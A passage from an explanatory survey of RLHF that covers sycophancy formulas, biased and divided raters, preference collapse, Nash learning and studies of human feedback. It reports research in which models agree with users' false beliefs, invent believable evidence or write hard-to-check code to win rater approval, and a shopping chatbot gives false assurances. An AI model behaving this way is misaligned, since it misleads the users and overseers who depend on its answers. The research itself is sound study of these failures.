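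The largest omission from these formulas is generalisation. Each formula treats prompts separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them, so training on one prompt can change its answers to others. Dierking and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions to favour one side of a cultural divide, such as individualism over collectivism. They kept all questions about work and family out of the training data, yet the models shifted about as strongly on those topics as on the ones they had trained on. The shift also appeared in free-form answers, and it happened with SFT, RLHF and DPO.

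## What theory predicts when raters are biased or disagree

The formulas for the ideal policies take the rewards as given. In practice the rewards come from people, who may like the wrong things and often disagree with each other. The same formulas can predict what happens in either case.

### When training makes a behaviour more common

Shapira and colleagues derived an exact condition for RLHF to increase a behaviour. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if reply $y$ shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. At the RLHF optimum, the share of replies that show it changes by

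$$\frac{1}{Z}\;\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(g(y),\, e^{r(y)/\beta}\right).$$

(Their β is the reciprocal of the one used here.) The covariance is positive when the reference model's replies with the behaviour tend to have higher values of $e^{r/\beta}$ than its other replies. Since $Z$ is always positive, the behaviour then becomes more common. The derivation also applies to behaviours other than sycophancy, such as refusals or hedging.

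For a yes-or-no behaviour that the reference model shows with probability $p$, the change can be written as

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z},$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over replies with the behaviour and $m_0$ is the average over the rest. In the Great Wall example with β = 1, $m_1$ is 4.48 for agreement and $m_0$ is 1.64 for the two corrections. The formula gives 0.2 × 0.8 × 2.84 / 2.21 ≈ 0.21, which is the rise from 0.20 to 0.41 found earlier.

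When β is large, optimisation is weak and $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, so only the average rewards matter. Agreement has an average reward of 1.5, while the corrections average 0.375 because plain ones are more common than tactful ones. The predicted rise is 0.16 × 1.125 / β, or 1.8 percentage points at β = 10. The exact formula gives the same figure to one decimal place.

Average rewards can be a poor guide to the effect of stronger optimisation, because the exponential gives so much weight to the highest scores. Suppose a model agrees half the time and every agreeing reply scores 1. The other replies are corrections, of which one in ten scores 3 and the rest score 0, for an average of 0.3. At β = 2, agreement rises to 55%, as the averages suggest. With stronger optimisation it falls, to 48% at β = 1 and 15% at β = 0.5, because the few high-scoring corrections gain so much weight.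 A developer who tested a lightly trained model could therefore wrongly expect further training to increase agreement.

The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the reference model nearly always gives the same kind of reply. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model that is confident of the facts, whatever the user believes, will hardly become more sycophantic. If the Great Wall model had initially agreed only 0.1% of the time, with the same rewards, RLHF at β = 1 would raise that to 0.27%. But this protection depends on β, and at β = 0.1 the same model would end up agreeing 28% of the time.

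### How rater bias gets into the reward

Optimisation can amplify a preference for agreement only if the reward already contains it. To trace that preference back to the raters, Shapira and colleagues look at comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one. For each pair, they take the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers agreement, then average over pairs. If the raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, this average equals the mean reward of agreeing replies minus the mean reward of correcting ones. In the example, the log-odds that a rater prefers agreement are 1.5 against the plain correction and 0.5 against the tactful one. Weighted by how common the two corrections are, they average 1.125, which equals the mean reward for agreement (1.5) minus the mean reward for correction (0.375).

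Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons even when agreement has a lower average reward than correction. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so fawning that it loses 99% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, yet its average reward is slightly below that of correction, because the tenth reply's reward is far lower than the correction's, while the other nine are only slightly higher. When the raters do not fit the Bradley-Terry model, the link between their bias and the reward is guaranteed only if the bias is large compared with the reward model's errors.

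Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's false belief. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it. Knowing whether it is true would be useful because a developer can more easily choose who rates which prompts than change what people like.

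### Which way reward models lean

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and guesses that it can. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies with an instruction to support the user's view and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. They scored the replies with three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons.

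On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. The share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest has more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. On the other prompts, corrective replies generally scored higher, so training on a mixture of both kinds of prompt could raise or lower overall sycophancy.

The 30 to 40% figure is uncertain because the two instructions may have produced replies that differed in warmth, confidence or length as well as in agreement, and the researchers did not control for this. Also, not every prompt contains a misconception. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

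The researchers then divided the prompts by which kind of reply the reward model scored higher, and applied best-of-N sampling to a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. The test is not fully independent, because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and picked the replies. It still shows that the score gap between staged replies predicts whether sycophancy will rise or fall when the reward model picks among replies that another model writes without such instructions. A version of that model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the version it started from, but that comparison covers only one pair of models and does not separate the two groups of prompts.

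The theory predicts the direction of a change more reliably than its size. Predicting the size for a real model would require knowing β, the rewards of all the model's likely answers, and how close training came to the optimum. Like the other ideal formulas, this one leaves out anything that carries over from one prompt to another.

### Penalising agreement

If the reward favours agreement, a developer can subtract something from the score of agreeing replies. Shapira and colleagues worked out how much. Among all policies that agree with a false belief no more often than the reference model does, one is closest to the ordinary RLHF optimum in KL divergence. RLHF reaches this policy if the reward of every agreeing reply is reduced by

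$$\lambda = \beta \ln\frac{m_1}{m_0},$$

or by nothing if this is negative. In the Great Wall example, λ is 1.0 at β = 1, which cuts the reward for agreement from 1.5 to 0.5. The new optimum gives the plain correction 30% of the time, the tactful correction 50% and agreement 20%. The model still learns tact from the raters, and agreement stays at its original level. That level is also the limit of what this penalty achieves: a reference model that was sycophantic to begin with stays just as sycophantic.

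The penalty requires a detector that can recognise agreement during training, and it should apply only when the user is wrong, because penalising agreement with true statements would teach the model to be contrary. Any detector also makes mistakes that the policy can learn to exploit, for example by endorsing a belief through selective framing without saying outright that it is true. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so in practice all prompts would share a single value. This keeps average agreement from rising, but agreement can still rise on some prompts.

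Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tried a similar penalty. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a reward model's internal activations, to recognise sycophantic replies, and subtracted its score from the reward. They set the weight so that the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the reward. They then had a language model write up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, telling it that the user liked the poem, telling it that the user disliked it, or not mentioning the user's opinion. GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive. As the number of candidate comments grew, the user's opinion had more influence on which one the ordinary reward model chose, but its influence shrank when the penalty was applied.

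Shapira and colleagues cite this as empirical support for a single penalty. It shows that the approach can work, but flattering someone about a poem is different from endorsing a false belief, and the experiment used best-of-N, so no policy could learn to exploit the probe's weaknesses. Papadatos and Freedman also left any trade-off with performance to future work. More recent evidence is less encouraging. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that sycophancy persists in five high-quality reward models. Removing a single direction from a reward model's internal activations reduced its biases about length, answer position and expressions of uncertainty, but sycophancy was harder to reduce. They suggest that such biases are entangled with signs of real quality, in which case a simple correction may shift the problem elsewhere.

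### One score for a divided population

So far, all the raters have had the same preferences apart from random variation. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give an example in which raters' preferences differ. A company trains a chatbot to advise American high-school students on college admissions, using feedback from its mostly well-off customers. Most of these customers would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This slightly improves the answers for most users but badly hurts those who need the information.

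In this version with invented numbers, each user gives every answer a value out of ten and always picks the one they value more.

| Answer | Value to wealthier users (60%) | Value to poorer users (40%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 5 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Grants | 4 | 10 | 6.4 |
| Campus jobs | 1 | 6 | 3.0 |

Suppose first that the data contain only comparisons of essay tips with grants. Essay tips win 60% of the time, so their reward is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher, even though grants have the higher average value. The comparisons don't record that the poorer users care much more, and every choice would be the same if grants were worth only 3 to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general result: when information that affects people's choices is missing from the data, no method can always recover the ranking of answers by average value from comparisons alone, however many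 there are. The ranking by learned reward does match the ranking by average value in some cases, for instance when people differ only by random variation that is the same for every answer.

Ignoring how strongly people feel is not always a mistake. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a system that gave full weight to strength of feeling could end up catering to whoever had the most extreme preferences.

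### Preference collapse

Optimisation can then make a model almost always give the answer that only a modest majority of raters prefer. If the reference model gives essay tips and grants equally often, the RLHF optimum at β = 1 gives essay tips 60% of the time, which matches the raters. At β = 0.1, it gives them 98% of the time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme form of this *preference collapse* in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. Without any penalty, a split of 51% to 49% is enough to make the model always give the majority's answer.

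Xiao and colleagues are mainly concerned about the reference model. Even at β = 1 and with a perfect reward model, the policy matches the raters' preferences only if the reference model was equally likely to give each answer. If it gave essay tips 99% of the time, RLHF would leave them at 99%, even though 40% of users prefer grants. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, one answer was often far more probable than the other. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because an answer's probability shrinks with every token. This makes the finding harder to interpret, since a model can express an opinion often even if each wording of it is improbable.

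A proposed remedy, *preference matching*, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for unlikely answers, equal to the negative logarithm of the answer's probability. The ideal policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, regardless of the reference model's probabilities. In the two-answer case, the policy suggests essay tips 60% of the time and grants 40% of the time.

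The reference model also kept the text readable. Without it, under plain preference matching, a small model's perplexity, a measure of how improbable its text is, rose from about 7 to more than 2,300. Xiao and colleagues therefore kept the KL penalty for answers that are improbable under the reference model, and used the new term only for the others. On Llama-2-7B at β = 1, this reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 on their measure. It also more than doubled the average length of the answers and lowered entropy, a measure of variety, from 1.05 to 0.79, which is disappointing for a method meant to protect minority views.

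Matching people's preferences is also a poor goal for questions with a right answer, and Xiao and colleagues do not recommend it for them. In the Great Wall example, a model that matched preferences would agree with the user 55% of the time, compared with 41% for ordinary RLHF at β = 1.

### Why the other answers in the data matter

Suppose campus jobs are added to the comparisons, with every pair equally common. Essay tips still beat grants 60% of the time, and they beat jobs 60% of the time too. Grants always beat jobs. On average, grants win 70% of their comparisons, essay tips 60% and jobs 20%, so the reward model now scores grants highest. No single set of scores can fit all three results, and the model predicts that 58% of users prefer grants to essay tips, when only 40% do.

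Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this is general. When people differ in ways that the reward model's inputs don't capture, its scores rank answers by their average win rate against all the others. This is equivalent to the *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives each candidate points for its place in each voter's ranking. Reward models therefore have the same well-known weaknesses as the Borda count. For example, the ranking of two answers can depend on a third, as it does here.

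Voters can also gain by lying. If the wealthier users pretended to prefer campus jobs to grants, grants would win only 40% of their comparisons, jobs would win 50%, and essay tips would rank first with 60%.

To deal with hidden differences, Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. A wide range is a sign that raters disagree. The team tested this on a data set in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, with no labels to show which was which. An ordinary reward model gave the harmful reply the higher score for 25% of a set of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. A model that estimated ranges, and scored each answer by the bottom of its range, did so for 13%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

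That is a small drawback, but the experiment measured only which answers the reward models scored higher, not how a chatbot trained on them would behave. Judging answers by their worst scores also favours answers that nobody strongly dislikes. This makes sense for dangerous requests, but it could reward bland answers to questions about politics or religion.

### Nash learning and the worst case

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how badly a method can serve a divided population on average. They define a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any permitted policy could achieve to the average value the method achieves, so a distortion of 1 would be perfect. Values run from 0 to 1, and a person prefers answer $x$ to answer $y$ with probability $\sigma(s(u(x)-u(y)))$, where $u(x)$ is the value of $x$ to that person. The number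 $s$, which they call β, describes how reliably people choose what they value more and is unrelated to the KL penalty.

Some loss is unavoidable. The curve σ flattens out, so a very strong preference affects choices less than in proportion to its strength, and a small group with a lot to gain can be invisible in the data. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

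$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

when there are many possible answers. At $s$ = 5, where people choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 more than 99% of the time, this is about 2.5. Even the best method might therefore achieve only 40% of the possible average value.

*Nash learning from human feedback*, a method from Munos and colleagues, attains this limit without using scores. It trains a model to predict how likely people are to prefer one answer to another, then uses those predictions to search for a policy whose answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of any rival policy that stays equally close to the reference model. If one answer beats all the others and the policy doesn't have to stay close to the reference model, the solution is to always give that answer. If the preferences run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, the solution is a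 mixture of answers.

RLHF has weaker guarantees. Its distortion at $s$ = 5 is between 2.5 and 6.4 if distance from the reference model is not limited, but can grow exponentially with $s$ if it is. The same results hold for DPO because Gölz and colleagues assume ideal conditions under which the two methods are equivalent.

Their proof of exponential growth uses three answers, *a*, *b* and *c*. Most people love *c*, find *a* slightly useful and get nothing from *b*, while a tiny minority values only *b*. Nearly all the comparisons involve *c*, so the rewards of *a* and *b* depend on how often raters prefer each to *c*. Because the minority prefers *b* to *c*, *b* gets a higher reward than *a*. The reference model almost never writes *c*, which leaves the policy with *a* and *b*, and RLHF trains it to write *b*. At $s$ = 10, a minority of one person in a thousand is enough to cause this if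 *c* is several thousand times as common in the data as the other two. The average value of *a* is then about 100 times that of *b*.

Real data are unlikely to be this lopsided. The proof relies on comparisons of answers very different from those the reference model writes, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two sets of answers match. They roughly match when a developer collects comparisons of its own model's answers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, but need not when it uses comparisons of other models' answers, as with the Qwen pairs used to train Olmo 3.

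Nash learning has a better worst-case guarantee than RLHF, but it can do worse in some cases. In the admissions example with three answers, raters prefer essay tips to each alternative by 60% to 40%, so Nash learning without a limit always gives essay tips, with an average value of 3.8. RLHF picks grants, with an average value of 6.4. Nash learning is also more complicated to run, because the policy has to do well against every permitted rival instead of maximising a fixed score. It also doesn't correct bias that the raters share. In the Great Wall example, raters prefer agreement to both corrections, so Nash learning without a limit would produce a model that always agrees.

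## Studies of the people who give the feedback

Theory can predict how a given bias in the raters would affect an ideal policy, but not which biases real raters have. Researchers look for these by analysing the choices in existing preference data, or by asking people to judge answers whose quality is already known. Both methods measure biases in the feedback that a reward model learns from, but not whether a trained model will inherit them.

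### How the comparisons are collected

Data sets differ in who compares the answers and what instructions those people follow. For HH-RLHF, a public data set from Anthropic, paid crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers as if they had written the request themselves. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors type their own prompts and vote between two answers, usually from different models. For Community Alignment, which is meant to capture differences in values, people in five countries chose among four answers to each prompt.

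Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected ratings instead of choices. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held about six conversations each. In each conversation, up to four of 21 models answered the participant's opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number, so that early scores would not anchor later ones. The scores show how strongly a participant preferred one answer to another, but different people may use the scale differently.

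### Agreement with the user

For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. They fitted a statistical model to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these features. It was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

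Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer people preferred, though it was not always the top one. With the other features held constant, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, so an answer that matched the user's views might be preferred 56% of the time over an otherwise similar one. Truthful answers also had an advantage.

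The same team then had crowdworkers compare two replies to each of 266 prompts in which a user stated a misconception. One reply explained the error, and the other was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts to agree convincingly. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without access to the internet. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The crowdworkers were not the people who held the false beliefs, so the experiment measured how well bystanders can spot a bad argument rather than how people react to being corrected.

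The reward model used to train Claude 2 made similar mistakes. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeing reply higher than the explained correction 45% of the time. When the correction had no explanation, it scored the agreeing reply higher on 95% of all the misconceptions.

Newer work confirms that raters lean towards agreement, but finds that much of this is reasonable. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how far each answer in 41,783 exchanges from three data sets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim was valid. In a check on 299 examples, the model matched the majority of human labellers 92% of the time. The table shows, in percentage points, how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

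| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The second row is no cause for concern, since those users had the facts right, but the +23.4 for Chatbot Arena is concerning. This figure fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, since Arena voters write their own prompts. But the support is weak, because the three data sets differ in their topics, models and instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that rewarding agreement with valid claims could still teach a reward model that agreement is good in general.

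A bias in the data does not determine how the trained model behaves, as Claude 2 shows. Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answers became less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Yet Claude 2 repeated users' mistakes more often as it went through reinforcement learning with the same reward model. It was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed.

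### Assertive wording

Raters may also mistake confidence for accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to score answers from 1 to 5 by their own criteria, and another group to check the same answers for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, far more than factual errors or details that contradicted the source text.

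The error checks were not fully reliable either. The researchers sometimes showed raters an answer written for a different request. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but also marked them as less factual, even though an off-topic answer can be accurate. A bad first impression apparently affected their other judgements.

In a further experiment, the researchers told models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and checked 300 of the answers for each type of error. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the authoritative answers. Crowdworkers also reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers acknowledge that their own labels are not an unbiased standard, but ordinary carelessness would not easily explain this reversal.

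Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. This does not show that assertiveness raised the scores, since good answers may simply sound more assured. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers raters scored equally highly. They call this finding preliminary, and the models differed in many ways besides whether they were trained with RLHF.

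### Length, lists and refusals

Researchers have worried about length since the first summarisation experiments. The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which reanalysed 29,347 answers from PRISM, comparing answers to the same prompt and adjusting for which model wrote each one. An increase in length of one standard deviation went with a rating 5.56 points higher, and the same increase in lists and headings with a rating 1.93 points higher. Refusals and disclaimers went with a rating 2.14 points lower. Cautious phrases made almost no difference, so hedging may matter less than the experiment on assertiveness suggests.

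These effects are small compared with the 52 points that typically separated one participant's highest and lowest ratings of answers to the same prompt. PRISM's designers had told the models to stay within about 50 words, so that length would not distort the ratings. A preference for 70 words over 40 is weak evidence of whether people prefer 1,000 words to 500. In another data set, analysed in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

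A preference for longer answers is not always a mistake. In their written comments, at least 24% of PRISM participants asked for longer or more detailed answers, while at least 7% asked for shorter ones. Chen and colleagues found that participants who had asked for brevity in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. Participants also saw longer answers as more factual and informative, and they may often have been right, since a longer answer has room for more facts.

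This makes length hard to remove from the reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues (2025), who tried two ways of separating reward from length. Both made the reward model less accurate overall and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where people wanted a longer answer. Correcting for length can also shift optimisation towards other features that raters like, most likely sycophancy and expressed confidence. But leaving the bias alone also causes problems, because Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), cited in the same paper, found that RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight length skew in the data.

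### Wrong answers that pass inspection

If raters overlook errors, training on their feedback might make a model's errors harder to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge a model's answers from before and after training.

In their reading task, a model received a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. The raters had passed a trial stage, earned more for correct judgments and did not know which model they were judging.

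The team used PPO to train models that had been through supervised fine-tuning only. For the reading task, it trained one reward model on Chatbot Arena votes and another on people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of passage. For programming, the team had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so it rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This reward agreed with the raters' verdicts almost as closely as the raters agreed with each other.

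| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but the models were correct barely more often. The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so the increase does not come from a change in which questions they got wrong. Raters judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort does not explain the increase either.

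The trained reading model produced more believable made-up evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so raters relied more on their own few tests. One of its programs passed every test a rater tried but only 26.8% of the full set.

The evidence that RLHF caused this is weaker than it first appeared. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code for the experiments. They found that neither reward model for the reading task saw the passage, so they could reward only how plausible an argument sounded. The model being trained saw at most the first few hundred tokens of the passage. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of these shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question, and in those cases the model could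 do little except guess and argue well.

Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the reward model based on Chatbot Arena. They supplied the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings, although they found that about 30% of the programming problems had also been cut short.

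In a reply published with the LessWrong version of the critique, the original team defended the restricted reward model as realistic, because people with little time cannot check a long article either. That is true of some rating work, but the raters in their own study did have the passage, and they do not explain why a developer would train a model on questions it cannot answer. The experiment still shows that people accept many wrong answers from a model trained to sound right, but not that ordinary RLHF produces such a model. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that misleading behaviour has occurred in products trained on users' reactions, which include OpenAI's thumbs-up data.

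### Better-informed raters

Wen and colleagues did not vary their raters' skill or time, so their study cannot show how much more of either would help. The programming result suggests that moderate help is not enough, since those raters had relevant training and could run the code. In a separate test, the team rewarded only correct answers, as a perfect judge would. Correctness rose and raters accepted far fewer wrong answers than after ordinary training, which suggests that much better judgement would help.

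Another way to inform raters is to have them wait until they know how the advice turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this with a shopping chatbot in *RLHS*. A customer needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, but can learn about the products only by asking the chatbot. A false assurance that a product has the feature can earn a high rating straight after the conversation, but is likely to earn a low one if the customer rates it after finding out that the feature is missing.

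Real purchases would have been slow and expensive, so the team had a larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, play the customer, simulate the outcome and give the feedback. The team used DPO to train one copy of Llama 3 8B on immediate feedback and another on feedback given with hindsight, then recruited 200 people to shop with the two chatbots.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
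|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the outcome (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

An unsuitable purchase scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored a positive number that was higher for a cheaper choice. Customers of the immediate-feedback chatbot therefore did worse on average than if they had bought nothing, but their first ratings did not reflect this.

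Both chatbots had the same base model and training objective, so this is good evidence that what the judge knows can change a model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence about human raters, because people tested the finished chatbots but did not give the training feedback. Shopping is also an easy case, since the product either has the feature or it doesn't. For career or medical advice, the outcome may take years to appear, and a simulation of it could be wrong.

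### Who the raters are

Even well-informed raters would disagree about matters of taste and values. In PRISM, the ranking of the 21 models depended on whose ratings Kirk and colleagues counted. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. The ranking also depended on the topic. Claude 2 did well in conversations on subjects the participants chose but poorly on controversial ones, while Zephyr 7B did the reverse. Rankings from random samples of 100 people also varied a good deal, so some of the regional differences may be due to chance.

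The researchers then simulated a small group choosing one model for everybody. In the American sample, groups of 100 men tended to choose models that the population as a whole rated lower than those chosen by representative groups of 100. Groups of 100 white participants chose slightly better models for the population as a whole than representative groups did, but worse ones for non-white participants. The most popular model would be a participant's first choice 45% of the time when shown with three others picked at random, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

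These simulations compared existing models, so they show that the choice of raters can change which model wins, but not how a model trained on one group's ratings would behave. All the participants were English speakers recruited through an online work platform, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

Group averages also miss most of the differences between individuals, and those differences are hard to learn. Chen and colleagues found stable differences in how much people reward length and other features, but about six conversations per person were too few to measure them well. Adding personal information improved predictions of a participant's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the average participant improved them by 1.11 points. In a follow-up called PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues (2026) recruited 530 of the original participants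 again two years later. Chen and colleagues report that fine-tuning on one person's preferences was only marginally better than fine-tuning on everyone's.

The same person may also judge differently from one day to the next. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged stress could change which answers raters reward. Suppose rested raters prefer a soothing reply to a measured one 40% of the time, strained raters do so 80% of the time, and strained raters supply 30% of the labels. The soothing reply then wins 52% of comparisons, and collecting more labels under the same conditions won't change that. If raters who share an employer and workload are strained together, checking whether they agree won't reveal the problem.

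This is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and the paper reports no measured effect. Most public evidence of strain among such workers comes from content moderation, which exposes them to disturbing material, rather than from comparing chatbot answers. Some workers may do both jobs, but published preference data rarely include workload, breaks or what a rater saw earlier in the day.

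## Experiments comparing methods on quality, generalisation and variety

Two training methods can produce different models from the same ratings. To measure the difference, researchers train copies of one model with different methods and run the same tests on each.

### SFT, best-of-N and RLHF from one base model

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared SFT, best-of-N sampling and RLHF on two tasks. (This is a different Kirk from the one who led PRISM.) For summarisation, they started from Meta's LLaMA 7B and reused Stiennon and colleagues' data, with about 120,000 Reddit posts and summaries for SFT and the human comparisons for the reward model. The RLHF model started from the SFT model and trained with PPO at β = 0.05. Best-of-16 served as a control because it used the same SFT and reward models without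 reinforcement learning. If it beats SFT by as much as RLHF does, the gain comes from the reward model rather than from reinforcement learning.

GPT-4 compared each summary with a human-written one. On Reddit posts, it preferred the model's summary most often for best-of-16, followed by RLHF and then SFT. On news articles, which none of the models had trained on, all three did worse by about the same amount, and the order did not change. In this task, RLHF's lead over SFT therefore carried over to new material but did not grow. Best-of-16 also beat SFT, which shows that using the reward model to select summaries was enough to produce a lead without RLHF training. The reward model also generalised well, predicting people's choices 75.8% of the time on Reddit summaries and 71.6% on news, where people also agree with each other less.

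The news result depends on GPT-4 being a reliable judge. To check this, the team had two people judge 25 summaries from each model on each test. GPT-4 rated the RLHF model's news summaries above the human-written ones 24% of the time, and the SFT model's 8% of the time. The two people did so 30% of the time for each model. Fifty judgements per model are too few to overturn the result, but they don't support it.

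For the second task, following instructions, Kirk and colleagues tested models from the AlpacaFarm project, which had also started from LLaMA 7B. They used three test sets: new instructions of the same kind as in training, a mixture from other sources, and requests with several linked steps, such as summarising the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance. RLHF beat best-of-16 on all three, and both beat SFT. Compared with the familiar kind of instructions, performance on the mixture dropped by about the same amount for all three methods, but on the multi-step requests it dropped much less for RLHF than for the others.

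This last result is the study's main evidence that RLHF generalises better, and it comes from one test set. RLHF models also tended to write longer answers, which could explain some of their advantage. Longer answers may suit a request with three parts, and GPT-4 may rate them higher regardless of the request.

### Variety of output

To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues had the summarisation models write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. One measure counted distinct word sequences, a second compared the summaries' meanings using a separate language model, and a third looked for logical contradictions between them. The RLHF version of LLaMA scored far below the SFT version on the first two and about the same on the third. The team repeated the experiment with OPT, an older family of models from Meta, and gave exact figures. These are for the largest OPT model, with 6.7 billion parameters:

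| Measure | Same post: SFT | Same post: RLHF | Different posts: SFT | Different posts: RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

A score of 0 for variety in meaning would indicate that all the summaries meant the same thing. The RLHF model wrote nearly the same summary each time it was given the same post, but its summaries of different posts varied as much as the SFT model's.

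LLaMA and the smaller OPT models lost some variety in their outputs across different posts. In the smallest OPT model, the score for variety in meaning fell from 0.73 to 0.63. Best-of-N barely changed this kind of variety, so the reinforcement learning caused the loss rather than the reward model. Kirk and colleagues took the loss as evidence that RLHF pulls a model towards one style whatever the prompt, but the effect was small and did not appear in the largest OPT model.

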